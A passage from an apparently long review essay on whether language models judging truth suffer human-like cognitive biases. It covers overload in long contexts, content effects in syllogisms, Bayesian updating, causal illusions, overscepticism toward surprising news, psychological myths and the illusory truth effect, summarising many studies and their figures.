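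Some of these changes arguably alter the problem as well as its presentation. Working out what "the latter" refers to is an extra step of reasoning. The analogies that left something to infer hid all but one of the example answers, which removes evidence about the rule. The results for similar analogies are the hardest to interpret. The instruction is to continue "the same pattern", but the surrounding examples share the target's subject and follow different rules, so it may not be clear which pattern to continue. Average accuracy was 21%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three permitted rules. The models may have followed the majority of the examples, as a person might. The mathematics and contextual results are better evidence that presentation matters.

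### A load score from inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of load in the models' internal activity. They ran each prompt through a model once, before it wrote anything, and calculated 30 features of the activity. These features describe how strong and how concentrated the activity was, how much it changed from layer to layer, and how closely the activity for the question matched the activity for the rest of the prompt. For each model, they trained a small neural network on these features to distinguish the high-load and low-load versions of a problem. The network's output, the Extraneous Load Score, runs from 0 to 1.

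One test of such a score is how often it ranks a high-load prompt above a low-load one, where 0.5 is chance. On problems the network had not seen, this rate was above 0.99 for the number of problems, secondary tasks and shuffling, 0.92 for similarity, and 0.71 for missing elements. Making the problems themselves harder cut accuracy by 16.9 points in mathematics and 56.6 in analogies, but changed the score by only about 6% of the usual gap between low and high load, up in one case and down in the other.

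This establishes that a change in presentation leaves a trace in the model, and that the trace does not simply reflect difficulty. It does not establish that the trace reflects load, because the network could be recognising the kind of prompt, such as one with shuffled lines. It detected secondary tasks almost perfectly, although they did little harm, and was worst at detecting missing elements, which caused by far the largest drop in accuracy on contextual problems.

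Gupta and colleagues also trained the network on four of the five presentation features and tested it on the fifth. It did well on the number of problems (0.99) and fairly well on shuffling (0.75), but was close to chance on similarity (0.58), missing elements (0.47) and secondary tasks (0.46). If all five used up the same resource, one would expect them to share a sign of it. Adding four pairs of examples of the new feature raised the average from 0.65 to 0.85, so the 30 measurements are useful, but the network mostly had to learn each kind of load separately.

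Irrelevant material had lowered models' scores by more than 20 points out of 100 on questions about real contracts and scientific papers. In a causal test, pushing two Qwen models' internal activity towards the low-load pattern raised their scores on such questions by only 0.42 points on average, compared with a change of −0.03 for a push in a random direction. At present the load measure is more convincing as a warning that a prompt is badly laid out. A version calibrated on actual losses of accuracy identified which of two presentations did more harm 87% of the time.

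### Too much text, or evidence in the wrong place

A model can fail on a long text because there is too much text or because of where the evidence appears. Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, calls the first problem context saturation. In this theory, a model's performance drops sharply once relevant and irrelevant text together exceed its working capacity, wherever the relevant text is. The second problem is a position effect, in which accuracy depends on where the evidence is even when the amount of text stays the same. Models often use evidence best at the beginning or end of a text and worst in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle".

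Adapala gave five models questions that require combining several facts, and mixed the relevant passages with irrelevant ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% of the questions correctly with no irrelevant text, and 82%, 78% and 72% at irrelevant loads of 20%, 50% and 80%. It scored 82% when neutral filler made the prompt equally long, so length alone does not seem to explain the drop to 72%.

This is weak support for the theory. Three of the other models scored zero even without irrelevant text, and GPT-4o often left out its final answer, so the result depends on one model. Gemini's accuracy declined gradually, with no sign of a threshold at W. The irrelevant passages came before, between and after the relevant ones, so adding more also changed the position of the evidence. A cleaner experiment would keep the evidence at the end and vary only the amount of irrelevant text before it.

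Position is easier to test because researchers can move the evidence without changing anything else. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) asked five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters whether claims were supported or refuted. They placed the evidence at eleven depths in prompts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and filled the rest with Wikipedia's article on llamas.

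Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the prompt, and usually lower in longer prompts. On one set of claims, Llama 3.1 70B was right 62% of the time with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. When the evidence came first, accuracy was at least 83% at every prompt length. When it was 70% of the way through an 8,000-token prompt, accuracy was 64%, barely better than with no evidence. Qwen3-32B's accuracy varied much less, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

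On claims about climate, the same Llama model scored 83% from the claim alone, but only 44% when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through 8,000 tokens. Missing the evidence can't fully explain the drop, because the model could then have fallen back on what it knew. With two possible answers, a score below 50% also suggests something other than guessing. The model may have strongly favoured one answer, or often failed to give a usable one. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, which is a reason to report d′ and c in experiments on load as well as on bias.

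Restricting a model to a fixed set of answers does not prevent overload. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model built to choose among given options. Its accuracy fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on texts of around 20,000, and it too made the least use of evidence in the middle of a text.

### Larger and newer models

Most of the models discussed so far are small or old, but Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real documents. Each model had to answer a question using a passage from a contract, and the researchers scored its answer out of 100 for overlap with the correct one. Adding 49 passages from other contracts lowered GPT-5's score from 68.5 to 40.8 and Sonnet's from 78.0 to 53.6. Some of those passages may have contained plausible answers to the same question, in which case the test partly measured whether the models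 could tell the contracts apart. In a test with scientific papers, adding six unrelated papers lowered GPT-5's score from 50.6 to 37.9 and Sonnet's from 42.3 to 27.1.

Irrelevant text can lower a model's score even when it doesn't resemble the task. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to eleven benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, to 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and to 48.0 with misleading text written for the question.

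Models from 2026 do better, but they differ greatly. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens long. On average, a model's overall score was 24% lower across all lengths up to a million tokens than across lengths up to 128,000, but Claude Opus 4.6's was only 8.5% lower. Where a text was too long for a model's context window, they cut out the middle, which accounts for some of the larger losses. Abilities also declined at different rates within one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding a particular item among similar ones fell from 85 to 50, while it remained excellent at learning a task from examples in the prompt.

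These declines appear mainly at lengths that few fact-checkers need, but a text can become more demanding without becoming longer. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) asked models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 to find a run of words that met some condition, such as alphabetical order. The models did well on several of the basic versions. They generally did much worse when the text contained runs that almost met the condition, or when they had to find every matching run instead of any one, although Opus improved on one task that required finding every run. Both changes increased how much of the text the models had to check without making it longer.

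The most recent evidence suggests that models often do better with less text, even when their context window has room for more. *You don't need long context* (2026) capped the amount of text that AI agents could keep in context while they worked, and had them condense it as they approached the cap. In one set of tests, GPT 5.6 Sol did at least as well under every cap as without one, and gained up to 4.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained up to 4.8 points and lost accuracy only under the tightest cap, of 16,000 tokens. The gains on a set of programming tasks were smaller, at 0.7 and 1.7 points. These improvements are modest, but condensing the text should have lowered the agents' scores if they had been using their long contexts well.

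### Is it the same thing as human overload?

Cognitive overload requires both a drop in accuracy and a task that demands more capacity than the judge has. Some model failures meet that standard. In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models puzzles in which a series of statements changes what various people are wearing or listening to. GPT-5 solved all the puzzles with 20 statements and 76% of those with 250. The researchers allowed 32,000 tokens for the puzzle and the answer together. At 250 statements, GPT-5 exceeded that limit in 32 of 350 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 268. Running out of tokens resembles a person running out of time, although the researchers set this limit themselves.

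Most of the other results fit this description less well. Psychologists explain much of human overload by working memory, which holds only a few items at once, so new items push out old ones. Nothing in the context window gets pushed out like this. Evidence in the middle of an 8,000-token prompt is still there word for word, but the model fails to find it or use it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested how well three models used the same evidence inside a long text and on its own. Two Qwen models recovered nearly all the benefit of the evidence when they received it in compact form, so their difficulty lay in finding and using it within the long text. Gemma 3 still had some trouble with the compact version.

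The memory task in CogLoadBench doesn't place the same demand on a model as on a person, so the parallel between them can be misleading. A person who has to remember "tiger, red, July" while solving a problem must keep rehearsing the words, whereas a model can look back at them in the prompt. By contrast, the digits in the Chilean experiment with COVID-19 headlines did burden the people who had to remember them.

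Models seem worse off than people in at least one respect. Song and colleagues cite research on proactive interference, in which earlier information gets in the way of retrieving a later update, and report that models are far more prone to it than people are. An unlimited memory for text would not prevent this and could even contribute to it, since the outdated version would never fade.

Gupta and colleagues chose their five features because studies of people had linked each one, or something close to it, to worse performance or to a limit on processing. For example, interesting but irrelevant details in a lesson reduce what students remember of the main ideas. But no group of people has yet worked through the CogLoadBench problems, so we don't know whether the features that hurt models most are also the ones that hurt people most. Kaiser and colleagues describe load in models in terms of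 computational constraints, not biological working memory. On present evidence, "overload" in models is a label for several kinds of failure that look similar in a model's output. Some involve a real shortage of capacity, and many involve competition between relevant and irrelevant text.

### A fact-checker with a long thread

Suppose a user gives a model a thread of 400 posts about a story that Iceland pays immigrants to marry, and asks whether the story is true. One post in the middle gives the official population figures. None of the studies above tested a frontier model on a real thread like this, so what follows is inference. The closest test, by Bernardelle and colleagues, used open models and filler text about llamas.

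Real posts would probably distract a model more than text about llamas does. Nearly all of them are about Iceland and marriage but lack evidence, like the on-topic documents that harmed performance most in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Several conversations run through the thread at once, as in the shuffled problems, and people write "he said the same" without naming him. If an early post gives a false figure and a later one corrects it, interference could lead the model to favour the false one. A system that retrieves 50 web pages about the story has much the same difficulty, although each page is in order.

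Asking a model for several verdicts at once may also worsen its answers. When GPT-5 had to answer questions about other papers alongside the target question, its score on the target fell from 42.3 to 29.0.

The obvious remedy is to have one step extract the relevant passages and another judge the claim from those passages alone. The results with compact evidence support this. However, the extracting step has to read the whole thread, so it can also miss the population figures. It could also introduce bias by selecting posts that all support the same conclusion. Discarding half of the useless posts would help mainly by shortening the text, and the full benefit would require discarding almost all of them.

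None of this applies to a model that judges a single headline, as in most experiments on misinformation. A 15-word headline leaves the context window almost empty and contains little that competes for attention. If the model misjudges the headline, it may lack the relevant knowledge, have done too little computation before answering, or be biased, but the length and layout of the text are unlikely to be the cause.

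## How plausibility and prior belief distort judgements of truth

A model that misjudges a short headline may be relying on how plausible the claim sounds. Psychologists have studied this habit closely with logic problems, because plausibility has no bearing on whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so any influence it has is an error. Some of the most detailed evidence about language models also comes from logic problems. These findings don't carry over directly to news, where a plausible claim is more likely to be true.

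### An invalid argument with a believable conclusion

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, give an example that amounts to this:

- Every student reads.
- Some readers write essays.
- So there are students who write essays.

The content effect is the influence of a conclusion's believability on whether someone judges an argument logically valid. Suppose all students are readers and some readers write essays. People often accept that it follows that some students write essays. That conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because its premises could be true and its conclusion false, if the readers who write essays were all non-students. If "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", the premises are still true and the argument has the same form, but "some students are professors" sounds wrong, and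 people are much less likely to call the argument valid. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so that models could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to people as well as to models such as GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. The easiest problems involved completing a sentence like "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models did well on these, and believability hardly affected their accuracy.

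Believability mattered much more for syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments like the one about students. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, people and most of the models were more sensitive to the logic. If the same thing happens with news, an agreeable or familiar-sounding falsehood would get less scrutiny than an odd one.

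The hardest problems were versions of the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. Suppose the rule is "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The right choice is D and 7, but people often choose D and 3. Realistic rules, such as one about the legal drinking age, made the task easier for several of the models and for people who took their time. The larger models generally did better than people, but they more often made the mistake of turning over a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply.

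Models err in the same direction as people and under similar conditions, but the cause is not settled. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy faulty inferences from human writing, or that they may favour believable conclusions because most conclusions in ordinary text are believable, so favouring them helps predict text. The second explanation doesn't require any human bias in the training text.

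In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) found that the effect extends beyond arguments about categories to arguments about what people must do and about what is certain.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of the effect in models' internal activity. They tested ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,280 syllogisms. Half had true conclusions, such as "some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "some dogs are cats". The table gives the share of arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

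| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 33% | 2% |

Believability raised the share of arguments the model judged valid by 39 percentage points for valid arguments and 31 for invalid ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect as the average of the two, which is 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. In signal detection terms, believability mainly shifted the model's response bias (c), from about +0.9 for unbelievable conclusions to about −1.0 for believable ones.

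A model's internal activity at any layer is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded this activity just before the model answered. They averaged it over the arguments that the model called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

v_validity = mean(called valid) − mean(called invalid)

The result is a direction that leads from "invalid" to "valid". The same method gives a plausibility direction when the model judges the conclusions alone as true or false.

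The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models the researchers examined most closely. For comparison, the researchers also calculated directions for two other distinctions, between harmful and harmless requests and between broader and narrower terms. Neither had a cosine similarity to the validity direction above 0.13.

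The overlap also affected the models' answers. In some of the later layers, when the researchers shifted a model's activity along the plausibility direction while it was judging validity, its answer often reversed, and shifting activity along the validity direction reversed judgements of truth. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger where the two directions were more similar.

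Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate validity from plausibility. They calculated the difference between a model's average activity when judging validity and when judging plausibility, and added 1.5 times this difference to one layer. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. Yet Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. It still made nearly as many mistakes, but they were less closely related to believability.

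It isn't clear what the shared direction represents. Some of the overlap may reflect approval in general, because "valid" and "true" both express approval and the answers in the comparison tasks don't. The study also doesn't establish why the overlap exists. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises, so models are trained on few valid arguments with absurd premises.

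The two directions can still overlap in a model whose answers show little content effect. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the content effect was much smaller (0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B), but across all the models the two directions were about as similar as before.

### A contest that penalised the content effect

In 2026, SemEval, a series of contests in language processing, included a task on the content effect. Entrants built systems to judge whether syllogisms in English and eleven other languages were valid. Some versions of the task added irrelevant premises, which the systems had to identify. One training example has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. In simpler words, it reads: "Not all canines are fish, no fish are mammals, therefore every canine is a mammal."

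The organisers ranked systems by a score that combines accuracy with the content effect (CE), both in percentage points:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes a task entry that scored 39, with almost exactly 95% accuracy and a content effect of 3.2. With the same accuracy and no content effect, it would have scored about 95.

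They argue that the score exaggerates the effect of random errors. The English test had 191 items, or about 48 for each combination of validity and plausibility, so a few random errors can look like a content effect. By their calculation, an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would have a measured content effect of about 2.3 on average, which would more than halve its score. They simulated unbiased systems and found that only four of the entries in the English task had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce. Some training labels were also wrong. Of the 21 errors that their system made in validation, ten were on arguments that the organisers had mislabelled.

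Another problem with the measure is that half of it is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility, so a system that tends to answer "valid" whatever the conclusion would appear to have a content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues used a measure that avoids this.

The most successful approach judged validity without using the content. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that converts each syllogism into symbols and looks up the result in a list of the 24 classically valid forms. It scored a perfect 100 on the English task. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, used a logic solver only to settle close votes among five combinations of model and prompt. On the training data, accuracy on invalid arguments with believable conclusions rose from 90.2% to 94.5%, a larger gain than for any other kind of argument. The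 overall content effect fell from 3.39 to 2.85, which is a small change given that the measure varied by more than a point between parts of the data.

Replacing "dogs" and "canines" with letters doesn't change a syllogism's form, which determines whether it is valid. The same substitution wouldn't work for a headline such as "Iceland pays immigrants to marry", because its truth depends entirely on its content.

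### When plausibility is good evidence

A judge of truth should therefore take plausibility into account, and Bayes' rule describes how much. In its odds form, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how likely the claim seemed before the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

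Suppose a judge gives the claim that stress is the main cause of stomach ulcers a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The judge then reads that antibiotics cure most ulcers. If this result is 20 times as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1/20. The posterior odds are then 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, a probability of 0.45/1.45 = 0.31, so the judge should now reject the claim.

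A second judge starts from the same prior but gives the evidence only half its weight. Evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, so halving its weight means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio, which gives 1/4.47. The posterior odds are then 9/4.47 = 2.01, and the probability is 0.67. This judge is less confident in the falsehood than before but still accepts it. With this prior and this evidence, so will any judge who gives the evidence less than 73% of its proper weight.

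Underweighting the evidence also leads to the opposite error, rejecting a surprising truth. Suppose a true claim has a prior probability of 0.05 and the evidence favours it by 40 to 1.

| Claim | Prior | Evidence | Belief with full weight | Belief with half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but false | 0.90 | 20 to 1 against | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Surprising but true | 0.05 | 40 to 1 in favour | 0.68 | 0.25 |

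A judge like this accepts too many falsehoods of one kind and rejects too many truths of the other kind, so its overall c could be near zero despite these errors, as can also happen with partisan bias.

Some errors involve no bias. A judge who has no further evidence and accepts every claim with a well-founded prior of 0.9 will be wrong one time in ten, and could not do better. But the prior has to fit the claims being judged. People who invent stories to deceive can choose plausible ones, so plausibility is a weaker sign of truth among claims that reach a fact-checker than among claims in general.

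### How much weight models give to evidence

A judge that gives evidence half its proper weight resembles the models tested in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025). The study gave models that had only been pretrained short texts such as "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is…". It used the probabilities each model assigned to possible continuations to calculate how far the model's odds between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare should move under Bayes' rule, and how far they did. On a logarithmic scale, the largest model in the study's comparison of families, with about 15 billion parameters, moved 0.48 times as far as the rule required. The others moved between about 0.3 and 0.46 times as far, and larger models usually came closer to the rule.

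The models had no instruction tuning, and the texts concerned tastes and topics, not disputed facts, so this doesn't show that a chatbot gives half weight to a fact-check. The shortfall was greatest for evidence whose text the models assigned low probability, which suggests that the method caused part of the shortfall. Noise in the estimated likelihood ratios would also make the updates look too small.

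In other tests, models have updated their beliefs more closely in line with Bayes' rule. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude an experiment previously run on people. Both models deviated measurably from the rule, as people did, but performed the task accurately overall. However, they nearly always treated the evidence as conclusive, so the experiment reveals little about whether models give evidence too little weight. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that, in simulated trials with several rounds of evidence, large models roughly followed Bayes' rule but discounted weak evidence that contradicted stronger evidence they had already seen. Models could likewise discount a weak correction that arrives after a strong false report.

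Models can also give evidence too much weight. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a forecasting system that put the chance of the cryptocurrency company Tether becoming insolvent in 2025 at 0.15. After the system was given five fabricated articles about Tether's finances, its estimate rose to 0.95. An increase that large is justified only if the articles are over 100 times as likely to appear if Tether fails as if it doesn't. Genuine articles also misled the system when they pointed the wrong way, apparently because it treated anything on the topic as strong evidence. A model may therefore give its prior too much weight in one setting and too little in another, and a single figure for how well models update would hide this.

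### Seeing an effect where there is none

People judging a claim can also be wrong about what the evidence supports. For example, someone who feels better after taking a pill may conclude that it works and not consider how many people recover without it. Psychologists call this error an illusion of causality, and it helps explain why people believe in useless remedies.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 lists of patients showing who had received a treatment and who had recovered. In every list, the recovery rate was the same with and without the treatment, for instance 40% in both groups. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The median rating was about 76 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Carro and colleagues counted only 0 as correct. GPT-4o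 mini never gave that answer, and Gemini gave it 20.5% of the time.

Prior belief in the treatments doesn't explain these ratings, because they were no lower for invented medicines and diseases than for real ones. The strict standard exaggerates the problem, because paracetamol does reduce fever and a list of a few dozen patients shouldn't persuade a doctor otherwise. Models may also avoid the ends of a rating scale. But the instructions described 50 as "quite effective", which is hard to defend for an invented drug that made no difference. The study had no human participants for comparison, didn't let the models reason step by step, and tested three models that are now old.

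### Rejecting surprising truths

In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model labelled a genuine video of a construction accident as fake on the grounds that the injury was "highly improbable". Such injuries are rare among builders, but people share videos of accidents because they are unusual. The relevant prior is therefore how often videos reporting such an accident are genuine, not how often the injury occurs.

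Language models can also be too quick to judge whole genres of news as fake. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models genuine articles from a collection of celebrity news and asked whether each was real. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called entertainment stories fake 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the stories in a more sober style made little difference, so the models were probably not reacting to style alone. In a sample of the errors, Lai found that models tended to treat claims about private life as impossible to verify.

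Gossip may well be false more often than hard news, in which case a lower prior is reasonable. But a lower prior also makes it easier to reject gossip that is true. The gossip site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. Lai also found that the tendency to judge gossip false was partly unnecessary. Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news halved its false alarms, and it still caught about as many fake stories. The same instruction did little for GPT-5.2.

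Events after a model's training data ends are harder to judge, because the model has no information about them and they may be surprising given what it learned. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked frontier models whether passages of recent news were fabricated. The models classified the invented passages as fabricated, but also nearly half of the genuine ones. They distinguished the two to some extent, perhaps from the writing or the sourcing, but were biased towards answering "fabricated".

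The sensible answer in many of these cases would be that the model can't tell. When Zhang and Stadie asked directly about some 20 events from 2026, every model answered "unknown" to all of them. So a model may admit ignorance when asked an open question, but call a true report fabricated when the question suggests that possibility. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking on Chinese misinformation, models acknowledged their knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time on average.

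### Fifty myths about psychology

Many falsehoods are old and familiar, and a model's training data probably includes both the claim and its refutation. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested four models on 50 such myths, including the claims that we use only 10% of our brains and that stress is the primary cause of ulcers. They asked whether each statement was true or false and counted every "true" as belief in the myth.

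With a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%. Koopman and Zuccon compared these rates with human figures of 63% and 51%, and an earlier study of 829 people found 43%. The models may have been trained on more refutations than most people have read. The myths come from a well-known book that debunks them, so a model could also have learned that statements of this kind are usually wrong.

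The models were much less reliable when the prompt contained a passage in favour of the myth. Koopman and Zuccon had a language model write a short case for each myth that left out any reason for doubt, then asked the models the question again with this passage included as information.

| Model | Neutral prompt | With a passage supporting the myth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% |
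| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 4% |

A language model can write a persuasive case for almost any claim, true or false, so the existence of such a passage is hardly evidence. By Bayes' rule, a judge who knew where it came from should barely move. The models didn't know, and the prompt told them to answer "given the following information", so some of the change may be obedience and not belief. They had the knowledge to resist, though. When the passage argued against the myth instead, three of the four accepted no myths at all and GPT-4o accepted 8%. An ordinary web passage usually reduced belief too, although Gemini's rose slightly, from 8% to 10%. (A user who professes belief in the myth also affects the answer, which is a matter of how models treat speakers.)

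Every statement in this test counts as false, so a low figure may reflect an ability to tell true statements from false ones or only a tendency to answer "false". Llama 4's resistance to the supporting passages has the same two possible explanations. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, one statement classed as a myth is that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people, which a well-informed judge might reasonably call at least partly true.

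The effect of the passages is ambiguous in the same way, since they may have made the models more likely to answer "true" to any statement that comes with an argument. Testing this would require adding true statements about psychology, preferably ones that sound as implausible as the myths sound plausible, with passages for and against each.

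## What repetition does to a model's judgement of truth

The passages that persuaded models to accept psychological myths contained arguments for those myths. A claim can also become more believable without any argument, just because the reader has seen it before.

### The illusory truth effect in people

In a typical experiment on the illusory truth effect, volunteers read obscure statements, such as "orchids grow wild in every continent", and do a task unrelated to truth, like rating how interesting each one is. Later they judge the truth of the same statements mixed with new ones, and they tend to rate the repeated ones as truer.

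Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated that repetition raised belief in a statement by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was 0.41 for trivia and similar statements but only 0.17 for headlines. Repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts, so in signal detection terms it mainly shifts response bias (c) towards judging familiar statements "true". Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth increased with the number of repetitions.

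The usual explanation is that people take ease of processing, or fluency, as a sign of truth. As Hassan and Barber point out, ease and truth often go together in everyday life, so people have reason to learn this rule. It misleads them when the ease comes only from repetition. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* adds that relative ease seems to matter most, since the effect appears reliably only when people judge easy and less easy statements together. According to a rival account, the referential theory, each encounter with a statement strengthens the links in memory between its ideas, and people judge well-linked statements to be true.

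Time pressure did not strengthen the effect of repetition in three experiments that psychologists at the University of Mannheim published in 2021. It should have done so if people relied on fluency because they had no time to consult their knowledge. In the first experiment, one group had 650 milliseconds to answer once the response options appeared, and the other had no time limit. Overall, people called 61% of repeated statements true and 51% of new ones, and the gap was no larger in the hurried group. Two more experiments, with recorded statements and other short deadlines, gave the same result. Across all three, the effect was 0.45 standard deviations under time pressure and 0.54 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

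Ye and colleagues also found that the time allowed for the judgement made no reliable difference to the illusory truth effect. The evidence on mental load is a little less clear, because an earlier experiment found a slightly smaller effect in people who were told to be accurate and had nothing to memorise. But people can show the effect even with plenty of time, so it is evidently not just an error caused by overload, and a language model might share it.

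The effect of repetition depends more on what people do when they first encounter a statement. In the pooled studies, the effect was only 0.10 when people had first judged whether the statement was true, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task.

### Repetition in training and in the prompt

A claim can be repeated in a model's training text or in its context window. Repetition in the training text changes the model's parameters and therefore affects every later conversation. Repetition in the context window does not change the parameters, and its influence ends when the text leaves the window.

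*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) describes an experiment in which Churina and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models further on text containing false claims. The larger the share of false claims, the more of the models' beliefs flipped. It is debatable whether this is an illusory truth effect. Models learn claims, true or false, by training on text, so absorbing a frequent claim is a normal result of training. The error is failing to discount copies of the same claim, which is part of what Scholten and colleagues call metacognitive myopia.

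Repeating statements in the prompt is closer to the laboratory experiments, because the same trained model judges both familiar and new statements. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, the first direct comparison of people and a model. They considered training GPT-3 on the statements instead, but thought this would be more like learning facts at school.

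In one study, 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated with a now-withdrawn version of GPT-3 each rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness. Each then rated another 32, half of which they had already seen. GPT-3's second prompt included its earlier ratings. When participants had first rated a statement for something other than truth, repetition raised the truth rating of a statement in the middle of the six-point scale by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. Repetition did not reliably raise ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness in either group.

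When the first rating had also been about truth, neither people nor GPT-3 showed an effect of repetition. GPT-3 could have matched people here simply by copying its earlier rating from the prompt. Its ratings of the statements also weren't much like people's. For example, it rated "Spiders have exactly six legs" as definitely true, while people gave it 2.0 out of 6 on average.

### Four models and a simulated news feed

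In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested whether the effect holds for newer models in a more realistic setting. They used the 100 statements from the 2023 study, about two-thirds of them false, and told each model to act as a Twitter/X user. The model saw five feeds of four posts each and could share a post, comment on it or ignore it. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three it had not seen on a scale from 1 to 7.

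Each model rated truth, importance, interest and cheerfulness in separate runs. Bouleimen and colleagues included the last three scales to detect a mere exposure effect. If repetition raises all four ratings, the model may just be responding more favourably to familiar text. They repeated the procedure with ten sets of filler posts per statement, three times each, and ran three of the four models at two levels of randomness, producing 336,000 ratings. The table shows the average difference between repeated and unseen statements.

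| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

All the differences are statistically reliable except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most. They attribute Qwen's result to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose even more. Llama shows a small truth effect, and GPT-5-nano shows none.

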